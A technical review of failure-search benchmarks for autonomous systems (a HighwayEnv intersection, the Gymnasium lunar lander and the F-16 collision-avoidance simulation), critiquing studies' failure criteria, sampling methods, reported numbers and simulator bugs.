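In the version that Delecki and colleagues use, the ego drives straight across and the intruder turns into the ego's lane. Four noisy readings at each of 24 time steps give a disturbance dimension of 96. A run fails if the two cars come within 0.06 units of length of each other. Six million Monte Carlo runs gave a failure probability of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1,200 failures. Those runs took 4.2 days on one processor core, or 60 milliseconds each. Each run took about four times as long as a pendulum run and longer than a run of any of the other three problems.

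According to its documentation, HighwayEnv by default divides positions by 100 m and speeds by 20 m/s before passing them to the controller. A lane 0.04 units wide is therefore 4 m wide, and the failure threshold of 0.06 units is 6 m.

Delecki and colleagues don't say which parts of the cars they measure between. HighwayEnv records each car's position as a single point at its centre, so a distance between centres is the most natural reading. Cars in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* are 5 m long and 2 m wide, so the centres of two touching cars can be at most 5.4 m apart, when they meet corner to corner. The 6 m threshold therefore includes every collision but also some near misses. Cars with centres 6 m apart have a 1 m gap between them if one is directly behind the other, and a 4 m gap if they are side by side. Measuring between the bodies of the cars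 would make the criterion looser still, because the gap itself could then be 6 m. On either reading, 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ is the probability of the cars coming within the threshold, and the probability of a crash must be lower.

Whether the threshold is suitable also depends on the intruder's route. Cars passing normally in opposite lanes have their centres about 4 m apart, so the same rule would count an ordinary oncoming car as a failure. This isn't a problem when the intruder always turns into the ego's lane, but it would be in a study that lets the intruder come from any direction.

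Among the failures, Delecki and colleagues found separate clusters of disturbances for the pendulum and the lunar lander but not for the intersection. This version of the intersection problem is therefore a poor test for mode collapse, because a method can concentrate on one kind of error without missing an obvious second kind.

### The June 2025 study: any starting position

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem much more varied. The ego still starts in the south but may leave by any of the other three roads. The intruder may come from any of the four roads and may turn left, turn right or go straight. The ego starts 35 to 65 m from the junction and the intruder 25 to 45 m. The ego's speed is 0.35 to 0.5 units per second and the intruder's is 0.35 to 0.45. The ego's speed is almost certainly meant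 to be 7 to 10 m/s, which is what HighwayEnv's scaling of speeds gives. The scaling used for distances would give 35 to 50 m/s, on a road with a limit of 10 m/s.

Both cars now follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and the intruder's δ is random. The model describes a car following another in the same lane, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how the ego's controller treats a crossing car as the car in front. The ego makes 23 noisy observations, so the disturbance dimension is 92. A run fails only if the cars collide, which is defined as the separation between them reaching zero. That separation can't be the distance between their centres, which would still be metres apart in a collision.

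In the framework described earlier, the disturbances alone decide whether a run fails. That is no longer true here, because the ego's destination and the intruder's driving style are random too. For a given starting state s₀, the study therefore aims to sample noise sequences ε from

p(ε | collision, s₀) ∝ P(collision | ε, s₀) · p(ε)

A noise sequence counts for more if it is likely under the disturbance model, p(ε), and causes a collision across many combinations of destination and driving style.

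The training method is close to DiFS, the diffusion method from the 2024 study, but DiFS assumes a single fixed starting state. Wang and colleagues give their model the starting positions and velocities as an extra input, so the trained model can generate dangerous noise for any starting state. Each training round generates 256 noise sequences and sets the new robustness threshold at the worst tenth of the results, whereas the 2024 intersection experiment used the worst half.

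They trained a separate model for each direction from which the intruder can arrive. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), a follow-up published the next month, explains that their first attempt, a single model for all four directions, neglected every direction but north because failures with an intruder from the north were so much more common that they soon dominated the training data.

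The reference failures came from three weeks of plain simulation on a computer cluster:

| Intruder comes from | Monte Carlo runs | Failures | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ |

The probabilities differ by a factor of about 520. An intruder from the south shares the ego's lane and, given the ranges of starting distances, is ahead of it in roughly nine runs out of ten. In those runs the ego only has to follow another car, which is what the Intelligent Driver Model is for. An intruder from the north is oncoming traffic, and a left turn by either car can cross the other's path. If all four directions are equally likely, the overall failure probability is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The north accounts for 87 percent of it,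 so a method could miss every failure from the other three directions and still estimate the total to within 13 percent.

### Scores against the cross-entropy method

Wang and colleagues compared their diffusion model with a cross-entropy method that uses a single Gaussian. The gain in the table below is the sampler failure rate divided by the failure probability. It is how many times more often the method produces a failure than plain simulation does.

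| Intruder comes from | Method | Sampler failure rate | Gain | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | Diffusion | 21.34% | 147,000 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – | – |
| West | Diffusion | 0.94% | 430 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.69% | 320 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| East | Diffusion | 1.60% | 170 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| | Cross-entropy | 1.38% | 150 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| North | Diffusion | 0.48% | 6 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
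| | Cross-entropy | 1.30% | 17 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The diffusion model did far better than the cross-entropy method in the south, where the cross-entropy method found no failures. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the failure distribution, which is widely spread with no prominent failure mode, so a single Gaussian fits it badly. In the north, the cross-entropy method produced failures almost three times as often as the diffusion model but covered only about half as much of the variety among failures. It produced too few failures at the two edges of the distribution and too many of a rare kind in the middle.

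The gains do not include training time, which was 16 hours for the south, 31 for the west, 33 for the east and 90 for the north, all on one older graphics card. If a run takes 60 milliseconds, as in the 2024 version, plain simulation on one processor core would need about 480 days to find 1,000 failures from the south. It would need only about 22 hours to find 1,000 from the north, which is less time than training the model took.

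Oddly, the rarest failures were the quickest to learn. One likely reason is that the noise affects the result more in the south. When the ego follows another car, a run of readings that place that car too far ahead will cause a crash on almost any route. In the other directions, a collision also depends on where the two cars are going and whether they reach the same spot at the same time. If only one of the ego's three possible destinations crosses the intruder's path, even the worst noise sequence can't cause a collision in more than about a third of runs. A sampler failure rate of 1 percent may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, although Wang and colleagues don't calculate that maximum.

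With an intruder from the west, the model missed more than half of the variety in the reference failures, so the paper's conclusion that the samples have high coverage in all scenarios is too generous. The paper also reports a single figure for each score, with no spread across repeated training runs, so small differences, such as 1.60 against 1.38 percent for an intruder from the east, could be due to chance.

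In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues compressed each 1,000-step diffusion model into one that generates a sample in a single step. This cut the time to generate 1,000 noise sequences from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds. Quality held up fairly well in the south, but in the north the sampler failure rate rose from 0.48 to 2.32 percent and coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20.

### What the ego under test is like

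The follow-up used the fast models to build a safer controller. At each step, the controller generates 200 noise sequences, simulates them, keeps the 40 that bring the cars closest together, and plans a path that stays as far as possible from the intruder's position in all 40. When the ego car gets too close to the junction for the models to be reliable, the controller reuses the last batch of sequences and takes the most cautious action that any plausible one calls for.

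In 130,000 runs with each controller, the original ego had 29 collisions and the new one had 11. The 29 is close to the 28 expected from the earlier Monte Carlo results if the intruder is equally likely to come from each direction.

In the same experiment, the original ego did not reach its destination within the 23 steps in 86.7 percent of runs. To reach it, the car had to be at least 10 m past the junction on the correct road. The new controller did little better, at 85.6 percent. The original ego collided in only one of every 4,500 runs, but it completed so few crossings that this amounts to about one collision for every 600 completed. The failure criterion counts only collisions, so a car that never entered the junction would score very well.

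### The noise level and the steering after a crash

Wang and colleagues write that they chose the noise level "to ensure a reasonable failure rate". That is sensible for a test problem, since even with this noise the southern failures took 707 million runs to collect. With much less noise, there would have been no reference failures to compare against. But it means that the experimenters partly chose the failure probabilities. These probabilities show how hard each direction is to search, but not how often a real car with real sensors would crash. The comparison between the two methods is unaffected, because both were tested with the same noise.

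The size of the noise is also unclear. Wang and colleagues give a variance of 1/0.15 for all four readings, which is a standard deviation of about 2.6, but they give no units. In HighwayEnv's scaled units, that would be an error of 260 m in position, far longer than the approach roads, and 52 m/s in velocity. In metres and metres per second, it would be 2.6 m and 2.6 m/s, which is large but believable. These units are more likely, but nothing in the published description confirms them. The 2024 study gives no noise level for the intersection, so nobody could reproduce its failure probability from the paper alone.

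Wang and colleagues note that the diffusion model missed a few reference failures from the south in which the cars moved sideways in an unusual way. They attribute the sideways movement to abnormal steering after the collision and regard these cases as too rare to matter much.

The sideways movement may have a slightly different cause, at least in HighwayEnv's current version. A comment in the code describes crashed cars as steering erratically, but the code sets their steering to zero. It also shifts a car's position on impact, which could produce the same sideways movement. The car then slows gradually, so one moving at 8 m/s when hit rolls on for about another 8 m.

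The recorded trajectories therefore include several seconds unrelated to why the car failed. Density and coverage compare whole trajectories, so a method can lose coverage because two similar crashes ended with the cars in different places. Cutting each trajectory at the moment of contact would solve this.

### Who caused the collision

In both versions of the problem, a run fails if the ego and intruder cars collide or come too close, regardless of which car was at fault.

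This matters more than usual in HighwayEnv because the other cars drive imperfectly. The Farama Foundation's *Intersection* page warns that their simple method of predicting collisions sometimes fails. Developers later traced this to an oversight in how cars detect their neighbours. According to the Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles* page, cars in the original version check for other cars only on their own lane segment. The approach, crossing and exit are separate segments, so an approaching car can fail to detect one stopped just ahead of it in the middle of the junction. Newer versions fix this, but the original keeps the old behaviour so that earlier results remain reproducible. Neither the 2024 study nor the June 2025 study states which version it used.

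HighwayEnv's priority rules can be used to roughly assign fault. An intruder from the east or west always has priority over an ego from the south, so the ego should yield. When the intruder comes from the north, a car turning left has to yield to one going straight. Either car could be the one turning left, and Wang and colleagues don't break the collisions down by route, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 1,892 northern failures, the most common kind, were the ego's fault.

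A published alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It defines a minimum safe gap for a car following another:

d_min = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

The rear car travels at speed v and may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time τ, after which it brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car travels at v_f and may brake as hard as b_f. If both cars are driving at 8 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 11.7 m. Once the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has to brake, and it is responsible for a collision if it doesn't. Similar rules for junctions account for which road has priority.

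Under this criterion, a run would count as a failure only if the ego did not make the required response and a collision followed. The ego would still be responsible if sensor noise made it misjudge the gap, so the test would still catch the failures it is meant to find. It would exclude collisions in which the ego had stopped correctly and the intruder ran into it.

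## The lunar lander

In the lunar lander problem, a small spacecraft descends toward a pad between two flags, and a controller fires its engines to land it gently. The 2024 diffusion study added noise to the controller's readings, as in the intersection problem. Failures are rarer in that version than in the other three problems. Researchers also disagree more about what counts as a failure here than in the other problems.

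### The spacecraft and its controller

Oleg Klimov created the lander, which is now part of Gymnasium. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page, the controller receives eight numbers: the horizontal position x and height y relative to the pad, the horizontal and vertical velocities, the tilt angle, the angular velocity, and a 0 or 1 for each leg showing whether it touches the ground. A main engine slows the descent, and two side engines turn the craft. In the discrete version, the controller fires one engine at full power or does nothing. In the continuous version, it sets the throttle, but the main engine can't run below 50 percent power.

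The environment's source code in the older Gym library, *lunar_lander.py*, defines the geometry. The simulator takes 50 steps per second. The visible area runs from x = −1 to x = 1, with the flags at −0.2 and 0.2. The ground is flat between the flags and random beyond them, with slopes of up to about 29 degrees right next to the pad. Each run starts at the top centre with a random push. The strongest sideways push would carry the lander out of view in about 2.5 seconds.

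A run ends when the lander's body touches the ground (a crash), when it drifts out of view, or when it comes to rest. The reward depends on a running score:

S = −100√(x² + y²) − 100√(vₓ² + v_y²) − 100|tilt| + 10 × (legs on the ground)

At each step, the controller receives a reward equal to the change in S minus a small penalty for fuel use. The reward for the last step is instead −100 if the lander crashes or leaves the view, and +100 if it comes to rest. A run that totals 200 points counts as a solution.

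Gymnasium also supplies a simple hand-written controller, which computes two targets:

target tilt = 0.5x + vₓ, limited to ±0.4 radians

target height = 0.55|x|

When the lander is off to one side or drifting away, it leans so that the main engine pushes it back toward the pad. For example, a lander at x = 0.4 with no sideways speed should lean by 0.2 radians (11 degrees) and stay at a height of 0.22. It comes down fully only as it nears the centre. The throttle settings are proportional to the differences between the target and measured lean and height, with damping terms for the speeds. Once a leg touches the ground, the controller stops correcting the tilt and only slows the fall.

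Version 1 of the environment added the leg sensors and a harder initial push, and version 2 added a penalty for using fuel and, later, optional wind. Version 3 fixed two faults that matter for failure search. Previously, the wind pattern carried over from one run to the next, so successive runs weren't independent, and incomplete clean-up between runs could make the simulation non-deterministic. Some known bugs remain. For example, the side engines' position on the body shifts with the tilt, which changes the torque they produce.

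### A soft landing in the wrong place

A lander that settles gently outside the flags has failed at its task, but Gymnasium treats this very differently from a crash. The Farama Foundation's newest documentation says that a run ends when the lander comes to rest "whether or not it is on the landing pad", and the lander earns a reward of +100 either way. The stable release's *Lunar Lander* page describes the +100 as a reward for landing safely, which a reader could easily take to mean landing on the pad.

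The reward barely penalises landing just outside the pad. A lander starts at a height of about 1.41, so coming down to the centre of the pad earns about 141 points, plus 20 for the legs and 100 for coming to rest. Fuel use takes off about 30, according to a comment in the code, which leaves about 231 points, or more if the lander also had to shed speed from the initial push. Coming to rest at x = 0.3, outside the flags, lowers the score by only 30 points, to about 200, which can still count as a solution. A researcher who wants off-pad landings to count as failures has to check the landing position separately.

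### The 2024 version

In their 2024 diffusion study, Delecki and colleagues tested a heuristic controller, probably the built-in one, on the continuous version. They added noise to the observed horizontal position and tilt at each of 200 time steps, so the disturbance has 400 dimensions. A run fails when the lander touches down outside the pad, and the run's robustness is the distance to the pad's edge at landing. They put the edge at |x| = 0.25, slightly beyond the flags, where an upright lander still has one leg between them.

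This criterion depends only on position, so a lander that crashes in the middle of the pad would apparently pass. The 200 steps also cover only four seconds of simulated time, and the study doesn't explain how it scores a lander still in the air at the end.

The noise in both readings has a variance of 0.31, or a standard deviation of 0.56. In the environment's units, the typical position error is nearly three times the distance from the centre of the pad to a flag, and the typical tilt error is 32 degrees. Failures are still very rare because the errors are independent and largely cancel out, so the average of 200 errors has a standard deviation of only 0.04. The lander misses the pad only if the errors are mostly in the same direction for much of the descent, and the failures in the study resembled constant offsets in the two readings.

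The environment's own code also randomizes the terrain, the initial push and, slightly, the engine thrust. Delecki and colleagues assume that the disturbances are the only source of randomness, which holds only if every run uses the same terrain, initial push and thrust variation. They don't say whether their runs did.

The failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ is about the chance that a normally distributed number falls more than five standard deviations from its mean. Failures are 200 to 375 times rarer than on the study's other three control problems. In the later intersection study, failures were rarest when the intruder came from the south, but even those were 2.6 times more likely than the lander's.

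Each run took only 22 milliseconds, about a third as long as an intersection run, but failures are so rare that the reference set needed two billion runs, which took 520 days on one core. The set should contain about 1,120 failures, so the estimated probability has an uncertainty of about 3 percent. Each search method in the study had a budget of 100,000 runs on this problem. With that budget, plain simulation would find at least one failure only about one time in 18.

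### Failure search as Bayesian inference

In an earlier study, published in 2023, Delecki and colleagues used a different lander and a different search method. They treated failure search as Bayesian inference, which updates a starting probability distribution (the prior) using evidence. The prior is the disturbance model, the evidence is that the run failed, and the updated distribution (the posterior) is the failure distribution. This let them use standard sampling software instead of inventing a new search algorithm.

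They chose Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or HMC, a kind of Markov chain Monte Carlo that uses derivatives. It treats the disturbance sequence x as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is U(x) = −log π(x), where π is the target density. Probable sequences lie in the valleys. Each round gives the ball a random momentum r and follows its motion in small steps:

dx/dt = r, dr/dt = −∇U(x)

The slope ∇U shows how to change every disturbance at once to make the sequence more probable under the target, so HMC can move a long way in one round and still reach a plausible sequence. A random step in hundreds of dimensions would usually make the sequence less probable. To correct for errors from the finite steps, the algorithm accepts the end point with probability min(1, e^(H_old − H_new)), where H = U(x) + |r|²/2 is the total energy. The study uses a version called the No-U-Turn Sampler, which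 stops each motion when the ball begins to double back.

The failure distribution itself has no useful slope on safe runs, so Delecki and colleagues smoothed its boundary. If Δ is the distance by which a run misses failure, their target is

log π(x) = log p(x) − Δ²/(2ε) + constant

where ε controls the smoothing. They found that values from 0.01 to 0.1 worked well. With ε = 0.01, missing failure by 0.1 multiplies a run's density by 0.61, and missing by 0.5 multiplies it by about four millionths. With ε = 0.1, the factor for a miss of 0.5 is 0.29. More smoothing makes it easier to move toward failure, but more of the samples are safe runs.

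HMC can still get stuck in one failure mode. To reduce this risk, the study ran separate chains from different starting points, with 1,000 samples in each. It used 10 chains for the pendulum, 20 for a car approaching a pedestrian, and 30 for the lander.

### The partially observed lander

The 2023 lander receives only noisy readings of its angular rate, horizontal speed and altitude, with noise standard deviations of about 0.14, 0.32 and 1. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing state from noisy measurements, combines the readings into a running estimate of the state, which the controller acts on. Because the estimate depends on earlier readings, the current physical state alone doesn't determine what the controller will do. HMC can handle this because it works on the whole run, but some other search methods can't.

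A run fails when the lander touches down at more than 6 m/s. In the most likely failure that HMC found, small errors early in the descent make the altitude reading slightly too low. Larger errors then make the reading too high, so the controller doesn't add thrust in time and the lander hits the ground hard.

The study compared HMC with plain Monte Carlo and with particle Gibbs, a Markov chain method that doesn't need derivatives. The car problem, in which any collision is a failure, closely resembles the crosswalk problem in the SPAIS study.

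| System | Method | Share of samples that fail | Mean log-likelihood of failures | Highest log-likelihood | Failures per second | Dispersion score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | HMC | 98% | −24.66 ± 9.59 | −8.18 | 8.0 | 0.75 | 22 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.02% | −21.42 ± 0.15 | −19.89 | 0.0011 | 0.00021 | 27 |
| | Monte Carlo | 0.3% | −18.44 ± 2.97 | −13.81 | 1.2 | 0.024 | 2 |
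| Car | HMC | 78% | −2.01 ± 20.00 | 0.53 | 7.8 | 0.020 | 40 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 17% | −0.71 ± 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.0065 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 |
| | Monte Carlo | 0.05% | −12.05 ± 0.06 | −12.35 | 0.85 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 |
| Lander | HMC | 16% | 1.68 ± 1.69 | 3.19 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 375 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.024% | 1.80 ± 0.21 | 2.12 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0032 | 810 |
| | Monte Carlo | 0.003% | 2.34 ± 1.09 | 2.61 | 0.17 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 |

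The log-likelihood is the logarithm of a run's probability density, so it can be positive. The dispersion score measures how widely the failures are spread. It is based on a grid over the space of disturbances and uses the distance from each grid point to the nearest failure, capped at one grid spacing. A score of 1 means there is a failure at every grid point.

HMC produced by far the largest share of failures on all three systems. On the car problem, it also found failures caused partly by the pedestrian's movement, while the other methods found only failures caused by sensor noise. In extreme cases, the car stopped completely and the pedestrian walked into it. The lander was the hardest system for HMC, and about five in six of HMC's samples there were safe.

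Some of the numbers in the table can't be right. For plain simulation of the car, the highest log-likelihood is lower than the mean. The speeds also don't match the other columns. If plain simulation of the lander used 30,000 runs, as HMC did, it found about one failure in 13 minutes, or 0.001 per second instead of the listed 0.17. The paper reports that HMC found failures 5 to 10 times faster than the other methods. On the lander, HMC was only 2.4 times as fast as plain simulation according to the speed column, but well over 100 times as fast according to the failure shares and running times.

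HMC's samples also don't show how common each failure mode is. For the pendulum, its failures had an average log-likelihood of −17.4 in the easier direction and −28.1 in the harder one, so the overall average of −24.66 means that about two-thirds were in the harder direction. Plain simulation draws failures in their true proportions, and its average of −18.44 suggests that only about a tenth of failures are in the harder direction. HMC's proportions are probably off because its chains rarely cross from one mode to the other, so the mix depends on where they start. HMC is therefore useful for finding which failure modes exist, but its counts are a poor guide to which one matters most.

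### The price of using derivatives

HMC needs the derivatives of the outcome with respect to every disturbance. The study computed them by automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. Everything in the loop has to support this, including the physics, sensors, filter and controller.

The lander's original controller was a lookup table, so Delecki and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate it and tested the network instead. An engineer who did the same would need to rerun the failures on the original controller, since some might be mistakes that only the network makes.

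Gymnasium's lander would be harder to convert. Its physics come from Box2D, a game physics engine that doesn't supply derivatives, and the lander's main engine jumps from off to half power. Commercial software is often harder still, because a tester may not have the source code.

The 2023 paper suggested training a differentiable approximation of the simulator. The same group's later methods, DiFS and SPAIS, did not use derivatives, though Delecki and colleagues kept a smoothed failure boundary in SPAIS.

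### Searching over starting conditions

Software testing researchers also use the lander, but they usually choose only how the run starts, then let a learned controller fly without altering its readings. The search covers two numbers, the horizontal and vertical parts of the initial push, instead of 400.

Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, presented a tool for this kind of testing and tried it on a publicly available lander controller. They kept the terrain fixed and varied each part of the push from −1,000 to 1,000, the same range that the environment uses by default. A run failed if the lander crashed or left the view. They compared three searches:

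- Random testing draws pushes at random.
- Evolutionary search starts with a random set and builds on the pushes that lead to the lowest rewards.
- Fuzz-based search keeps a pool of pushes that expose weaknesses and gives priority to those where a small change has a large effect.

The controller landed safely from most starts. The evolutionary and fuzz-based searches found specific clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the controller was especially unsafe when the push was down and to the right. The controller fired the left engine more often in the evolutionary and fuzz-based tests, and the main engine more often in the random ones. Gross and colleagues give no failure counts, so their results don't show which search is most efficient.

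Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, allowed pushes of up to 1,500, which a comment in the environment's code recommends to make the game harder. Their method, Prior Random Testing, puts each new test in a wide gap between earlier ones and favours the edges of the range, where the push is strongest. It took about 70 tests on average to find its first failure, compared with 533 for random testing and between 567 and 836 for four other methods. In a separate set of 100,000 random tests, the controller failed 164 times.

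Those failures also clustered where the push was down and to the right. The method did well partly because its assumption about where failures lie was correct. Lin and colleagues add that searches guided by low reward can be misled, because gentle pushes lead to safe landings with low rewards. The formula for S probably explains this. A lander that starts fast earns points for slowing down, more than 100 with the strongest pushes.

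An elaborate search may be unnecessary when there are only two numbers to vary. A grid of 100 by 100 pushes would cover the whole range in under four minutes at the speed of the 2024 simulations. Searching over starts finds situations that the controller handles badly even with perfect readings, while searching over noise finds sequences of wrong readings that make it fail. Lin and colleagues used other controllers to check that a safe landing was possible from the failing starts.

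### What counts as a failure

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses another rule. The lander fails if it doesn't land safely on the pad within a set number of steps, so even a perfect landing is a failure if it takes too long. The table applies each study's rule to two simple cases.

| Study | Failure criterion | Gentle landing well off the pad | Landing on the pad at high speed, with only the legs touching |
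|---|---|---|---|
| Delecki and colleagues, 2023 | Touches down at more than 6 m/s | Pass | Fail |
| Delecki and colleagues, 2024 | Touches down off the pad | Fail | Pass |
| *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* | Doesn't land safely on the pad in time | Fail | Depends on what "safely" means |
| Gross and colleagues | Crashes or leaves the view | Pass | Pass |
| Lin and colleagues | Lands off the pad or too fast | Fail | Fail |

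The rule for what counts as a failure can be unclear even within one study. Gross and colleagues illustrate a failure with an image of a lander that, according to the caption, landed on the left side of the pad. Under their stated criterion, that would be a failure only if the lander had also crashed.

Failure rates from these studies therefore can't be compared. Plain simulation gave about 3 in 100,000 for the 2023 lander, 5.6 in ten million for the 2024 one, and 1.6 in 1,000 for the controller that Lin and colleagues tested, but each rate is for a different event. For example, a controller that always landed gently at x = 0.3 would fail every time under the 2024 criterion but never under the *Gimitest* one.

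## The F-16 ground collision avoidance problem

The F-16 problem has the most complicated dynamics of the four. A simulated fighter dives toward flat ground, and its autopilot has to level the wings and pull up in time. Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues published the simulation in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (2018) as a challenge for formal verification. They wanted a model closer to those aerospace engineers use, because verification studies had often treated aircraft as points moving along simple curves. Failure search researchers later added random sensor noise.

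### The aircraft

Thirteen variables describe the aircraft:

| Variables | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V, α, β | Airspeed, and the angles at which air meets the nose from below (angle of attack) and from the side (sideslip) |
| φ, θ, ψ | Roll, pitch and yaw angles |
| P, Q, R | Roll, pitch and yaw rates |
| North, east, h | Position and altitude |
| pow | Engine power, which lags behind the throttle |

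*Adaptation of F16 model*, a University of Illinois copy of the Python code by Stanley Bak, one of the benchmark's authors, contains the full equations. Three relationships matter most in a recovery:

dθ/dt = Q cos φ − R sin φ

dQ/dt = q̄Sc̄Cₘ / I (when the aircraft is not rolling or yawing)

dh/dt = V sin(θ − α) (with level wings and no sideslip)

The first equation shows why the autopilot levels the wings before it pulls up. Pulling back on the stick produces a pitch rate Q about the aircraft's own axes. At 45 degrees of roll, only 71 percent of that rate raises the nose toward the horizon. At 90 degrees none of it does, and when the aircraft is inverted, pulling back steepens the dive.

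In the second equation, q̄ is the pressure of the oncoming air, S is the wing area, c̄ is the average width of the wing from front to back, and I is the aircraft's resistance to pitching. The coefficient Cₘ describes how the air turns the nose at a given angle of attack and position of the elevator, the control surface on the tail that pitches the aircraft. In the third equation, the aircraft's direction of travel is lower than the direction of its nose by the angle of attack.

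Three of the 13 variables (compass heading, north position and east position) can't affect whether the aircraft crashes, because the ground is flat.

### Wind-tunnel tables and a polynomial fit

Engineers usually measure coefficients like Cₘ in a wind tunnel, using the aircraft or a scale model, rather than calculate them from the aircraft's shape. They store the results in tables. The benchmark offers two versions of this data. The Stevens version looks up values in the tables and interpolates between them. Bak's tables have an entry for every 5 degrees of angle of attack from −10 to 45, so the slope of the force changes abruptly at each entry. These abrupt changes are awkward for verification tools and for search methods that use derivatives. The Morelli version replaces the tables with smooth polynomials fitted to the same data.

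The polynomials are reliable only within the range of the data. Comments in Bak's code give limits of −10 to 45 degrees for angle of attack and −30 to 30 degrees for sideslip, but the lines that enforce them are disabled. Outside that range, terms up to the fifth power can produce forces that no real aircraft would experience. A search method could therefore find a crash caused by the polynomials rather than the autopilot.

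The polynomial version, which is the default in this copy of the code, also appears to count some aerodynamic damping twice. Its formulas already include the air's resistance to rotation, but the code adds the damping from the tables too. At zero angle of attack, the pitch damping coefficient is −5.19 in the polynomial and −5.23 in the table, so the simulated aircraft resists pitching about twice as strongly as it should. Studies that use different versions may therefore be testing noticeably different aircraft.

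### The inner-loop controller

The F-16's designers made it slightly unstable so that it would manoeuvre better. Its pilots tell a computer what motion they want, and the computer moves the control surfaces.

In the benchmark, two linear-quadratic regulators do this job, one for pitch and one for roll and yaw. Each uses a linear approximation of the aircraft and minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. Together they take commands for upward acceleration (Nz), roll rate, and a combination of sideways acceleration and yaw rate, which normally stays at zero. For each command, an integrator adds up the error over time so that a small, steady error eventually produces a correction. The three integrators increase the total number of variables from 13 to 16.

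With the gains in Bak's code, the elevator angle in degrees is

elevator = −0.75 + 157(α − 0.039) + 31Q + 38.7z, where dz/dt = Nz − Nz command

Angles in the formula are in radians, and a positive elevator angle pushes the nose down. If the angle of attack is 1 degree above its normal value, the formula adds 2.7 degrees of nose-down elevator. If the acceleration stays 1 g below the command for a second, z falls to −1 and the formula adds 38.7 degrees of nose-up elevator. The elevator can move only 25 degrees, so it would reach its limit.

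Heidlauf and colleagues calculated the gains for a single flight condition, which is 502 ft/s at 1,000 ft in Bak's code. A better controller would adjust the gains as speed and altitude change, but the team left this out to keep the benchmark simple.

### Three levels of difficulty

| Level | Variables | Task | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2: airspeed and engine power | Reach a target speed | Within 5% of the target within 60 seconds |
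| Medium | 7: airspeed, angle of attack, pitch, pitch rate, altitude, engine power and one integrator | Reach and hold an altitude without rolling or turning | g-force between −2 and 9 |
| Hard | All 16 | Recover from a dive | Altitude at least 0; the other requirements can also apply |

Even the easy level includes cases at 2,200 ft/s at an altitude of 20,000 ft, about twice the speed of sound. The thrust tables in Bak's code stop at the speed of sound, and beyond that the code extrapolates linearly from the last two entries.

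At the medium level, the controller can break the g-force limit if the target altitude is too far from the current one. In one example from the paper, the g-force drops below −2 after half a second. Too much positive g can make a pilot black out, while negative g drives blood into the head, so the lower limit is much closer to zero than the upper one. F-16 pilots therefore often roll upside down and pull to descend quickly, instead of pushing the nose down.

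### The recovery, step by step

The hard level models an automatic ground collision avoidance system, or GCAS. Its recovery has four stages:

1. The autopilot waits for a short time.
2. It rolls the aircraft until the wings are level.
3. It pulls up at 5 g until the nose is above the horizon.
4. It returns control to the pilot.

A real F-16 system inspired the benchmark, but Heidlauf and colleagues state that their code and recovery logic are "in no way connected" to it. *AeroBenchVV*, the page for the benchmark's MATLAB code, repeats this and calls the models "still very simple" compared with those used in practice. It also warns that later releases may be incompatible with the original, so a study needs to state which release it used.

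A rough calculation shows how much altitude a recovery needs. If the aircraft flies at a constant speed V with its wings already level, and pulls n g from a dive at angle γ, it loses

(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

At the benchmark's usual speed of 540 ft/s, an aircraft pulling up at 5 g from a 30-degree dive loses about 300 ft of altitude. Before the pull-up begins, it descends at 270 ft/s, so each tenth of a second of delay adds 27 ft to the altitude lost.

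### Pass and fail

A run fails if the altitude drops below zero. The g-force limits of −2 and 9 can also apply, and further limits check that the aircraft stays within the model's valid range.

The code's g-force variable, Nz, is zero in level flight, when a pilot feels 1 g, so a pull-up command of 5 means 6 g for the pilot. If a user enters the limits −2 and 9 without converting them to this scale, the code accepts anything from −1 to 10 g as felt by the pilot.

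The checks on the model's validity are weaker than they look. Bak's checker accepts limits on altitude, g-force, speed, angle of attack, sideslip and roll rate, but in the Illinois copy it never tests the speed limit. The sideslip limit has "Deg" in its name, but the simulator stores sideslip in radians, so a user who enters 30 to mean 30 degrees effectively sets no limit.

### From all starting states to random noise

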